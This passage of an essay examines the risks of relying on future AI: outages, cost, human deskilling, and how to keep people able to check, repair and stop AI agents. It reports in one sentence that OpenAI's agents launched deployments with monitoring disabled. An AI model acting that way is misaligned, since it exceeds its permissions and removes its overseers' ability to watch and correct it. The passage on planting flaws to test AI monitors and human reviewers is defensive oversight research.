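Having two suppliers gives less protection if both fail together. On 3 September, users had trouble with Claude, ChatGPT and Grok. Lyon (2026), in *Vibe coders faced with frontier AI outage*, reports that 15 OpenAI services had problems and that several Claude models were affected. It is unclear whether Gemini also failed, because Google's status page showed no fault but an outage tracker had received hundreds of complaints.

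If two suppliers are each down 1 percent of the time and their failures are independent, both are down for 0.01 percent of the time, or about 53 minutes a year. If they always fail together, a team with both loses about 88 hours a year, the same as a team with one. The true figure is presumably somewhere in between. A single day when both fail isn't enough to estimate it, but it is a reason not to count on the 53 minutes.

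An outage of a few hours hardly matters to a cleanup that has already waited six months. It matters much more if the booking system breaks during the outage and nobody on the team can repair it without an agent. An AI company faces an equivalent danger if it loses the AI monitors that watch its other agents. People can't take over monitoring 30,000 agents at short notice, so the safe response would be to stop the agents until the monitors work again.

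### When the model costs too much

A team that can't pay for a model can't use it, even if the model remains available. 404 Media's *Companies Are Throttling Employees’ AI Use Because It’s Too Expensive* cites leaks and sources from companies including Amazon, Adobe, Atlassian and Citi, which describe employers urging staff to use less powerful models and some cutting off access to certain models. Adobe is ending unlimited access to Claude. In at least one case, spending on AI tripled to more than $15 million a month.

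AI companies have contributed to this by charging business customers for usage instead of a flat fee. The change weakens Graham's argument that cleanup stops competing with new features once agents do it in the background. If every background job adds to the bill, cleanup still competes with new features, but for money, and managers have rarely prioritized cleanup.

AI bills can rise because people use AI far more, even if the price of a given repair doesn't. But the team that deferred its cleanup needs a model that is both good enough and cheap enough, and the first model that is good enough may cost too much. If a new model can reorganise the booking code but costs more to run than two weeks of a programmer's time, the team has gained nothing by waiting for it.

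AI companies run their own models, so what they give up for automated alignment research is mostly computing power they could have used for something else. A company short of money would find that computing power harder to spare. If the shortage also slowed its next model, alignment research would have more time, but the company could cut the number of agents working on it.

Outside researchers have to pay the listed price. At that price, the median OpenAI researcher's usage costs $600 a day, or about $150,000 over 250 working days, and the heaviest users' costs $7,000 a day, or about $1.75 million. A small independent group could not match that for even one researcher without special access or a large grant. If alignment research comes to depend on running agents on this scale, independent researchers, who are free to criticise a company's safety claims, may be the first who can't afford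 to check those claims.

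## How people lose the skills these plans still need

If a plan to rely on future AI fails, people usually have to do the work themselves. The programmers would clean up the booking code by hand, and an AI company would have its researchers take over from its agents. This fallback works only if those people still have the skills. People can lose a skill when a machine does the work that kept them in practice. This is called deskilling, and a team can easily miss it while the machine works well.

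### Why automation leaves people the hardest work

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) explained how operators in industrial plants and aircraft lose their skills. Engineers automate the tasks they can, often because they consider the operators unreliable, and leave the rest to the operators. The operators also have to watch the machine and take over when it fails, but they no longer do the routine work that would have kept them ready.

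An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level with a few well-timed adjustments, while an inexperienced one makes the output swing above and below the target. Bainbridge warned that a once-skilled operator who has only been watching a machine may now be inexperienced. Taking over is also harder because something has probably gone wrong by then, and the process needs unusual actions.

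Knowledge also fades without use, because people recall what they use often. They learn how a plant behaves mainly by acting on it and seeing what happens. They also need to know what the plant is doing at the moment. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived up to half an hour early to get a feel for this, but someone who has to step in during an emergency doesn't have that time.

Suppose the programmers who maintain the booking code used to fix 100 bugs a year, and agents now fix 95 of them. The programmers still have to fix the other five, which are probably the hardest, with a twentieth of the practice they used to get.

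Watching the agents work wouldn't make up for this. Bainbridge cites experiments showing that even highly motivated people can't stay attentive for more than about half an hour when watching a display where little happens. If a company uses a computer because it makes better decisions than people do, people will also struggle to tell which of the computer's decisions are wrong. An AI company has the same difficulty when its agents produce safety research that its reviewers couldn't have produced.

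Bainbridge thought that the most successful automated systems might need the most operator training, because their operators rarely have to step in. An agent that fails once a year is more useful than one that fails every week, but the people who work with it get much less practice dealing with failures.

Teams can lose skills in three ways. Experts get out of practice, beginners never learn because AI does the tasks they would have learned on, and organisations lose knowledge that colleagues used to pass on by helping one another. Experts may recover their skills with practice, but beginners would have to learn them from scratch. When Bainbridge wrote, many of the people watching automated plants had once run them by hand. She reported a concern that these plants were "riding on their skills", which later operators would not have. All three losses also make comprehension debt harder to reduce,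 since people who seldom read code take longer to understand what an agent wrote.

### Experts who get out of practice

The best-known evidence about experts comes from colonoscopies, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into bowel cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 to mark possible growths on the doctor's screen. After that, the date of the examination determined whether the AI was on. The study compared examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before it was introduced with those done without it in the three months after.

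Before they started using AI, doctors found at least one adenoma or cancer in 28.4 percent of 795 patients. After they had started using it, they did so in 22.4 percent of the 648 patients they examined without it, a drop of 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Inexperience can't explain the drop, because the 19 doctors had been practising for almost 28 years on average and had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

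But other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. They performed 1,382 examinations in the second period, including those with AI, compared with 795 in the first. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, and the researchers had no data on how long each examination took.

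The drop remained after the researchers allowed for patients' age and sex, but it was much larger among the female doctors. The five women's detection rate fell from 37.5 to 22.4 percent, while the 14 men's fell from 25.2 to 22.4 percent, a drop that could be due to chance. The average number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the overall detection rate without AI was 25.7 percent, well below the American target of 35 percent, so the result may not apply to American doctors.

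*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), a newer trial, found no lasting loss. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after they stopped. The table shows both studies, but only the changes within each row are comparable, because the Polish figures are for adenomas and cancers and the Norwegian ones are for polyps of at least 5 millimetres.

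| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after exposure to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

For both Norwegian groups, the difference between the first and last columns could be due to chance. The less experienced doctors found more polyps with AI, but there is no clear sign that they learned from it or came to depend on it.

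The timing may explain why the two studies disagree. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI by the last phase, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may disappear once doctors stop using AI. This fits Budzyń and colleagues' explanation that doctors who rely on AI become less focused and less motivated without it. Doctors with decades of experience are unlikely to forget within three months what an adenoma looks like, but they could easily get used to waiting for the AI to mark it.

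The Norwegian trial has weaknesses too. It had no group that worked without AI throughout, so ordinary learning over the two years could have hidden a loss among the less experienced doctors. Two of them performed fewer than 20 examinations in the last phase.

Evidence that experts lose skills to AI is thin. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence in only one study, the Polish one. But even a temporary loss of skill would matter to a team that lost access to its model as suddenly as Claude Fable 5's users did, because the team would need those skills right away.

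The Polish figures also show how deskilling could make AI look more useful than it is. The doctors' detection rate was 28.4 percent before AI was introduced. Afterwards, it was 25.3 percent with AI and 22.4 percent without it. Comparing only the last two figures would suggest that AI improves detection, even though both are below the original rate. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that this effect inflated the benefits in earlier trials. Zhou replies that this is hard to support without checking whether the doctors working without AI in each trial had used it before. An AI company could make the same mistake if it measured the value of its agents by comparing how well its staff now work with and without them.

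### Beginners who never learn

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), published by Anthropic, tested what happens when programmers learn something new with AI. The 52 software engineers in the trial, most of them junior, had used the programming language Python at least weekly for more than a year but did not know Trio, a Python library for programs that handle several tasks at once. They had 35 minutes to build two features with Trio, and a randomly chosen half could use an AI assistant able to write the entire solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

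The AI group averaged 50 percent on the quiz and the other group averaged 67 percent, although Anthropic's chart shows the second figure as about 65. The gap of 17 percentage points, which Anthropic calls "17% lower", is about a quarter of the other group's score. It was largest on questions about debugging, the skill a team needs most when an agent's code breaks. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, which could be chance.

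The programmers without AI made more mistakes and had to fix them alone, which the researchers suspect is how they learned to debug. The researchers also watched screen recordings of the AI group and sorted the participants by how they had used the assistant.

| How participants used the AI | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |
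| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Began with questions, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Relied on it to debug or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |

The seven who asked the AI only about concepts scored about as well as the programmers without AI and took slightly less time. This suggests that using AI doesn't have to prevent learning. But the groups were tiny and the participants chose their own approach, so those who asked about concepts may already have been better programmers.

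The trial doesn't prove that AI makes people "slower and dumber", a conclusion that some readers drew and that the software engineer Sean Goedecke questions in *How does AI impact skill formation?*. The AI group was no slower, and the quiz tested knowledge of one library a few minutes after a single short task. The trial can't show whether the programmers who handed the work to AI would learn Trio later if they needed it. It does show that people can finish a task in a new subject without learning much about it, and a company that judges junior staff by finished tasks wouldn't notice.

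Other recent studies also find that the effect depends on how people use AI. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), participants solved logic puzzles alone, then with simulated AI help on request, then alone again. Those who had asked for help did worse in the last round. Participants also asked more often when help cost less, so falling prices could make the problem worse. As in the Trio trial, participants chose how much help to use.

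*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025 and looked for signs of AI use in their practice records. Stronger signs went with slower improvement among ordinary users, but not among users who had also been on teams for elite contests. Among newer users who reached the main university contest, those whose habits had shifted most towards AI tended to do better without it. The paper suggests that contests that ban AI admit people who use it to practise more effectively and exclude those who use it to avoid practising. Two programmers can therefore produce equally good work with AI even if only one of them could do it alone.

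Nobody has shown that AI is eroding skills across a whole profession. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains why it is hard to tell whether this is happening. Experiments can test what people can do without AI, but only in small groups. AI companies' usage records cover huge numbers of people but don't show what those people could do alone.

### Knowledge that colleagues stop sharing

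An organisation can lose knowledge even if its members are as skilled as before. *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026) interviewed 13 junior software developers, most of whom said they learned less deeply with AI than through reading and trial and error. In 12 of the 13 accounts, they no longer asked senior colleagues about implementation, syntax or choice of library, because AI answered those questions. They still asked about the project's conventions, business rules and overall design.

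Asking AI instead of colleagues saves senior developers time, and the questions that still reach them are the ones AI is least able to answer. But colleagues often pass on more than the answer. If a new programmer asks how to round a price in the booking code, a senior colleague might explain the syntax and mention the dispute with a hotel chain that led to the current rule. An AI model could explain the syntax equally well, but it couldn't mention the dispute unless somebody had written it down.

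Similar changes have begun inside AI companies, though the evidence is anecdotal. Several teams at OpenAI used to hold regular sessions to help researchers whose experiments weren't working. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding sessions to spend the time on other improvements. Researchers also posted less in one of the main internal channels for technical help, and OpenAI doesn't know of another human-run channel that took over those questions. OpenAI presents this as progress because, it says, coding agents now solve many of these problems faster. That may well be true, but the people who used to help also get less practice and hear less about what is going wrong.

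One Anthropic employee said work there used to run on small favours, such as helping a colleague get a script running. Claude is faster, the employee said, but each request to it is "a lost bid for human collaboration". In another remark that Anthropic also published anonymously, an employee said that on days when everything breaks, they realise "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore", which is close to what Bainbridge predicted.

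These remarks describe how two people felt, and neither company has reported testing whether its staff can still do the work without AI. OpenAI's researchers probably still get a fair amount of practice, since agents often need their help with longer tasks. The researchers will get less practice as agents improve, even though the remaining failures will be harder to fix.

Open-source projects may be more vulnerable, because many already have too few maintainers. They find some new ones through Google Summer of Code, in which experienced contributors mentor newcomers. *Mentorship, Interrupted* (2026) argues that generative AI is disrupting this route and making mentors more important.

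### Whether employers are hiring fewer beginners

Beginners also can't learn on the job if nobody hires them. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, studied American payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million workers a month. They ranked occupations by how much of the work AI could do. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and grew by about 10 percent in the rest. Relative to the less exposed group, employment in the exposed jobs was therefore

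0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81,

or 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace. The gap was 15 percent a year earlier. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample grew.

Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. The losses were concentrated in jobs where people use AI mainly to automate tasks, and in jobs that depend on knowledge people can write down. Experienced workers did better in jobs that depend on knowledge gained through practice. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI may be taking over the routine, easily checked tasks that used to justify hiring beginners. If so, companies are relying on experts who learned by doing tasks that companies now give to AI instead of beginners.

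The study does not show that AI caused the gap, which shrinks when the researchers account for the education an occupation requires. Some of the divergence also began before ChatGPT, and the gap is larger in these payroll records than in national surveys. HRD's *Is it really AI hollowing out Canadian junior jobs* describes a rival explanation, remote work, from the economists Peter John Lambert and Yannick Schindler. Jobs exposed to AI are largely the same ones that people can do from home. When Lambert and Schindler separated the two effects, remote work still predicted a fall in junior hiring, but the effect of AI largely disappeared. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also tested remote work, partly with Lambert and Schindler's own data, and the gap they had found remained. The disagreement is hard to settle because AI exposure and remote work overlap so much.

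Canadian evidence gives less reason to blame AI. Statistics Canada's *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (2026) found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025, whether or not a job was exposed to AI. MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* reports that a later Statistics Canada study found little sign that AI had caused the fall in youth hiring. The Bank of Canada also sees no broad change in the labour market yet, but it thinks AI may be influencing which workers employers need.

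If a plan relies on human experts as a fallback, the number of people learning matters more than the cause, because even if remote work is to blame, there will be fewer experts later. The effect also takes years to appear. Suppose it takes eight years to train an expert who can rescue a failing system. A company that stops hiring beginners in 2026 won't run short of experts until about 2034, unless its current ones leave. If it starts hiring beginners again then, the first new experts won't be ready until 2042. One year of weak hiring would do little damage, but the damage from many such years would be hard to repair.

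### Skills people can let go and skills they gain

People don't need to keep every skill. Few programmers, for example, need to remember the exact spelling of every command, and Anthropic gave this less weight in its quiz because it expects such knowledge to matter less as AI writes more code. If agents can reliably fix broken experiments, OpenAI's researchers can spend their time on something more useful than help sessions. Losing a skill matters when people need it to check the AI's work or to carry on without AI.

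People also learn new things with AI. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (2026) surveyed 331 Microsoft developers about what AI lets them do. Of these, 45 percent described doing familiar work faster, 36.9 percent described work they could not do before, and 12.4 percent described new kinds of work, such as building and directing agents. These are the developers' own accounts, and nobody tested what they could do alone, so it is unclear whether someone who builds their first phone app with an agent could build another without one.

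The same survey suggests that AI can sometimes preserve shared knowledge. Agents needed standards and background information that developers had kept in their heads, so the developers wrote them down. If the booking programmers record their rounding rule and the dispute behind it for an agent, the next person they hire can read that record too.

Some people also protect their skills without anyone telling them to. One junior developer in *Verification-Conditioned Use* refuses to use any function without understanding the reason for it. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present at night, or the operators would switch it to manual control. She took this as a sign of how much skill matters to people, partly because it lets them know they could take over if they had to.

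## Which human abilities to keep and how to keep them

The skills most worth keeping are the ones people would need if their plan to rely on future AI failed. If the model never becomes available, they have to repair or rebuild the system themselves. If it does the work badly, they have to notice, and if somebody withdraws it, they have to keep essential services running. Even a model that does exactly what people ask is little use if they can no longer say what they want. An AI company also needs people who can decide to stop its research and people who can choose research directions, because models may improve at everything except choosing them.

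### Six abilities and the signs of losing them

| Ability | Sign that a team has lost it |
|---|---|
| Saying what a system should do | Two people responsible for prices give different answers about the rounding rule, or both have to ask the model |
| Judging whether work is right | Reviewers approve work that contains errors somebody put there on purpose |
| Running essential services without the newest model | With the model switched off, staff can't take a booking or refund a customer by the end of the day |
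| Repairing or rebuilding | Nobody can fix by hand a kind of bug the team used to fix by hand, or restore the system from a backup |
| Choosing research directions | Researchers have no next experiment to propose until they have asked an agent |
| Deciding to stop | Nobody can name a result that would make them halt a project, or knows how to halt it |

These signs are easy to miss in ordinary work, because the model answers the question or fixes the bug before anyone finds out whether a person could have. A team can check for most of them in a day or two by switching the model off. Research judgement takes longer to test. Researchers could rank ten possible experiments before seeing an agent's ranking, then compare both rankings with the results months later. They would have to repeat this many times for the comparison to mean much.

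### Decisions that only people may make

Pistillo and colleagues want AI companies to list the decisions they will never leave to agents. Their examples include approving a large training run, deploying a new model inside the company, shutting agents down and weakening the monitoring of agents. The booking company's list could be much shorter, perhaps just changing the refund rules and deleting customer records. Such a list helps preserve skills because someone who has to approve every large training run has a reason to keep up with what the runs involve.

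It is unclear which of these decisions AI companies have committed to leaving to humans. Human approval can also become a formality, as suggested by the trial in which experts chose their agent's favoured option 86 percent of the time. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) discusses a proposed rule that no AI system should improve itself or other AI without explicit human approval and assistance, but notes that the criteria for meaningful approval remain unclear.

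Pistillo and colleagues suggest testing human approval by having agents occasionally submit a deliberately flawed proposal and counting how often people reject it. For example, an agent might recommend releasing a model but leave a failed safety test out of its summary. Anyone who checked the full results would reject the recommendation. If people approved six of 20 such proposals, the company would know that its approvals offered much less protection than it had assumed. Companies would also report any case in which an agent made a decision reserved for people. This is a realistic worry, since OpenAI's agents have already launched deployments with monitoring disabled.

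### Planting flaws to test reviewers

A company can test the review of everyday work in much the same way. Someone hides known flaws, such as code changes that would let an attacker in, among the agents' real output and counts how many get past both the AI monitors and the human reviewers. The company also needs an automatic block to keep the flawed code from reaching customers if everyone misses it.

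Apollo Research has done this with AI monitors. It planted failures of varying severity in real records of agents' work to test automatic reviewers at Anthropic and OpenAI. Nobody has published a comparable test of the human reviewers behind those monitors, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for human reviewers as future work. Airports and laboratories have much more experience testing people.

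At many airports, software adds pictures of guns, knives and bombs to X-ray images of real bags and records whether the screener notices. The tests also give screeners practice, since people are more likely to miss things they rarely see. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025), analysed 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. Screeners who spotted more of the fake weapons were also better at catching testers who tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. A score one standard deviation higher went with nearly 50 percent higher odds of catching the tester.

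However, the scores overstated how well screeners found real weapons, because they found the false ones more often. Average scores also rose over the four years, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the screeners had improved or had come to recognise the pictures. Each screener had to see about 100 pictures for a score reliable enough for rough comparisons, and about 200 for a score that might have consequences for the screener.

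AI safety reviewers see far fewer cases than airport screeners do. The airport aimed to put a false weapon in 2.9 percent of bags. At that rate, a reviewer would have to read about 3,450 transcripts to encounter 100 planted flaws. People at Anthropic review about 50 transcripts a week, so even one person reading all of them would need more than a year. The company could plant a flaw in every fifth transcript and reach 100 in ten weeks, but reviewers would soon learn to expect them. The company could instead score the team as a whole rather than each reviewer. If the team missed 20 of 100 planted flaws, its true miss rate would probably be between 13 and 29 percent, which is precise enough to show whether the review is working.

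An AI company should have somebody outside the review team plant the flaws used to test it. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2016), an audit for the US Congress, reports that when a contractor repeated covert tests at 40 American airports, screeners did worse than when local staff had run them, apparently because local staff had trouble keeping the tests secret. Testing can also lapse unnoticed. For an extended period, some airports switched off the software that shows screeners false weapons because it didn't work with new X-ray machines, and nearly 14 percent of airports reported no results in 2013. GAO has since marked its recommendation on complete reporting as implemented.

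US clinical laboratories must analyse test samples whose correct values only the tester knows. Parsons, Reilly and colleagues (2001), in *Evaluation of Blood Lead Proficiency Testing*, sent laboratories the same material both as an announced test and disguised as blood from ordinary patients. The laboratories got unacceptable results on 4.5 percent of the announced samples and 17.7 percent of the disguised ones. In the first phase, seven of 22 laboratories would have passed on the announced samples but failed on the disguised ones. Parsons and colleagues thought most of the differences were too small to matter medically. Still, reviewers who know they are being tested may also do better than usual.

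Houston's forensic laboratory slips invented cases into its normal work. Hundl, Neuman and colleagues (2019) explain in *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* that this tests the laboratory's whole quality system. An AI company could similarly plant flaws in its agents' work before the monitors see it. Flaws placed directly in the human reviewers' queue would bypass the monitors, so they would not show what the monitors miss.

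It is less clear that testing makes people better at the job. A report quoted by the laboratory-quality site Westgard found no study that unequivocally shows proficiency tests reduce errors on patients' samples. GAO reports that covert tests at American airports in 2017 still found deficiencies in screeners' performance, although the false weapons had been in use for years. Planted flaws are therefore a good way to discover problems in reviewers' performance, but the company still has to fix them, for example by training the reviewers or giving them fewer cases.

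### The time from alarm to repair

Spotting a problem helps only if somebody fixes it soon enough. Pistillo and colleagues propose measuring the total time from an agent's action to the alarm, then to a person's review, and finally to the repair. In the OpenAI incident that took two and a half hours to stop after a person began looking, that last stage was about nine-tenths of the total, so a faster monitor would hardly have helped.

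Companies have published little else of this kind. Anthropic says that people almost always review a flagged transcript within a week of when it was created, but that doesn't show how long the repair takes. Pistillo and colleagues would also keep a separate count of problems that agents resolve on their own, because otherwise many quick automatic fixes could hide a few slow human ones.

A team can detect declining skills by taking the same measurement both with and without AI. Suppose the booking programmers still fix a typical fault in an hour with an agent, but their time without one has risen from three hours to two days over the past year. Customers would notice nothing, but the programmers would be losing their ability to repair the system without AI.

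### Regular work without AI

Airlines have faced the problem of fading skills for decades. Officials at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American airlines, estimate that pilots use automation for 90 percent of flying time. In 2013 the agency urged airlines to give pilots more chances to fly by hand. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General found in *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016) that the FAA had never checked whether airlines did this. Two of the nine airlines the auditors visited discouraged flying by hand in normal conditions, and only two analysed how often their pilots used the autopilot.

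A team that wants to know whether its programmers can still work unaided should test them instead of relying on their own estimates. The audit cites a study of 30 experienced airline pilots, 80 percent of whom said they usually flew by hand below 10,000 feet. Yet their average scores for different manoeuvres ranged from 2.4 to 3.2 on a five-point scale, below the FAA's standard of 4.

Recent practice seems to matter. *Flying the Needles* found that it predicted precise control of an aircraft better than total experience did, and that long-haul pilots, who get less of it, performed worse. Werfelman (2015) describes a simulator study of 16 pilots whose control skills held up well even when they rarely practised, though some had trouble with mental tasks such as keeping track of their position without a map display. The two studies differ on how quickly the physical skill fades, but programmers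 and researchers depend mainly on mental skills, so they should spend their unaided time working out why something broke rather than typing routine code.

The FAA's *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency* (2017) advises airlines to let pilots occasionally fly whole departures and arrivals by hand, when the captain judges that the weather, traffic and crew's condition make it sensible. It warns against quotas such as ten hours a month unless scientific evidence supports them. The booking programmers could follow the same principle by repairing low-risk faults themselves and using their AI agents when a fault stops customers from paying.

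People can also avoid practice if it makes them look bad. According to Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025), some pilots avoid flying by hand because they fear setting off alerts in the systems that monitor flight data. A programmer whose manager counts finished tasks has a similar reason to avoid working without AI, so the manager should leave days spent practicing without AI out of the count.

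Exercises also need surprises. The Inspector General's audit cites NASA research suggesting that what pilots learn from predictable training scenarios may not carry over to real emergencies. In a quarterly exercise, somebody could cut off the main model without warning and introduce an unfamiliar fault into a test copy of the booking system.

The US Navy has revived a skill it had largely given up. In the late 1990s, the Naval Academy stopped requiring celestial navigation, which means finding a ship's position from the sun and stars. The academy began teaching it again in 2015, partly because an enemy might jam or hack GPS. Less than 20 years had passed, so the Navy still had officers who had learned the method before the break. A skill would be much harder to revive if everyone who knew it had retired. Even with the course restored, an exercise at sea is needed to show that a crew could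 find its way without GPS.

### Readable records and a fallback model

Records help people take over work they haven't done for a while. The booking programmers could write down 20 sample bookings, each with the correct price and the reason for that price. A future model could learn from these examples what the system should do, and the programmers could turn them into tests. They could check whether the record is good enough by asking a colleague from another team to price ten unusual bookings with it.

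*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* recommends that developers thoroughly understand the safety-critical details of how they train and test their systems, even when AI does the work. An AI company could list the claims that a safety assessment depends on, the experiment behind each claim, and a result that would disprove it. A researcher who wasn't involved could then try to explain the assessment from the list alone. Any claim the researcher couldn't explain would need a better record or more research.

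Losing the main model also does less damage if the team has a weaker one ready, as Claude Fable 5's users had with Opus 4.8. An older model from the same supplier is convenient, but the same outage or dispute could make both unavailable. The team could also keep a copy of an open-weight model, which anyone can download. The supplier can't take that copy back, but the team needs suitable computers and somebody who knows how to run it.

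The programmers should also test a fallback model regularly. Every few months, they could give it ten repairs that the main model recently did and record how many it completes and how much help it needs. They should repeat the test whenever they change their tools, because an upgrade could break the fallback, just as new X-ray machines interrupted the airport tests. For an AI company, an older model may also be safer for monitoring other agents in an emergency, because people have had longer to study its faults.

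### What practice would cost a team of ten

Suppose, for illustration, that ten programmers each work 220 days a year and work without AI on one day in ten. If they get half as much done on those 220 person-days, the team loses 110 person-days of work. It loses another 40 to four one-day exercises without the main model, assuming the exercises produce nothing customers can use. The total is 150 person-days, or about 7 percent of the team's year.

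To pay for itself, the practice has to prevent a loss of at least

yearly cost ÷ yearly chance of a failure in which the practice helps.

If that chance is 10 percent, the practice must save 1,500 person-days each time such a failure happens. At $800 per person-day, that is $1.2 million.

| Practice | Yearly cost in person-days | Loss it must prevent at a 10% yearly chance of failure |
|---|---|---|
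| Quarterly exercises only | 40 | 400 person-days, or $320,000 |
| Unaided days only | 110 | 1,100 person-days, or $880,000 |
| Both | 150 | 1,500 person-days, or $1.2 million |

The full programme is probably too expensive for a small booking company that could take reservations by phone for a few days. It would be better off starting with the exercises, which also show whether people need more practice, and adding unaided days only if they struggle. No evidence supports the figure of one day in ten, so the FAA's warning about quotas applies here too. An airline's scheduling team could easily decide differently. Southwest's $1.1 billion loss was about 9,000 times the cost of the full programme, although practice alone might not have prevented it.

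As agents get better, people give up more output each time they work without them. But even if an unaided day produced nothing by comparison, the team would lose the 260 person-days that the full programme takes, or about 12 percent of its working time.

### Whether competitors leave time for practice

A company in a race may refuse to give up even 12 percent of its staff's time for practice. If human work set its pace, it would fall about six weeks behind over a year, roughly as long as Anthropic's delay to pretraining. The delay would probably be shorter, because agents could keep working while people practised. The company could also limit practice to staff who make the decisions reserved for humans, review flagged work or would have to stop the agents.

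Still, the airlines' record suggests that voluntary advice won't achieve much when practice has drawbacks. The law requires American airport screeners and clinical laboratories to take their tests, so nobody gains an advantage by skipping them. Pistillo and colleagues want a US government task force to write a standard for what AI companies must report, including how many planted flaws their reviewers miss. A company whose reviewers missed half the flaws would have to tell the government, although the standard wouldn't make anyone practise.

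### If people can no longer check the work

A harder objection to answer is that practice won't help if future systems rely on arguments people can't evaluate, which *Automated alignment is harder than you think* warns may happen. Testing reviewers with planted flaws can't rule this out, because people can plant only flaws they understand. Reviewers might catch every planted security hole and still approve a safety argument with a mistake that no person could find.

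If the objection is right, practice at judging research on its merits will eventually lose much of its value. So will practice at choosing research directions, at least where people can't understand what the choices involve.

People would still have to say what a system should do. When OpenAI used about 10,000 agents to settle the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, the agents produced 130 billion tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write) in 88 hours. Pistillo and colleagues estimate that one person would need 3,500 to 4,500 years of full-time reading to get through them. Nobody has to, because a computer checked the proof, but people still had to make sure that it proved the right statement. Alignment has no equally exact statement to prove, so it is even more important that people can explain what they want and notice when a proposed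 definition leaves something out.

The ability to run and rebuild essential services also stays valuable, because people need to understand only the services and the older tools, not the newest model. It also lets people stop using a model. If a hospital can't treat patients without a certain model, its managers can hardly switch it off, even if they have good reason to distrust it.

People can decide to stop without knowing whether a new system is dangerous, as long as they recognise that they can't tell and treat that as a reason not to continue. An AI company could set a rule in advance that it won't train a stronger model unless the people who sign a safety assessment can explain why it should be right. The advice to understand the safety-critical details would then limit how capable a system the company could build. The company would also have to practise shutting down today's agents,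 while people can still stop them.
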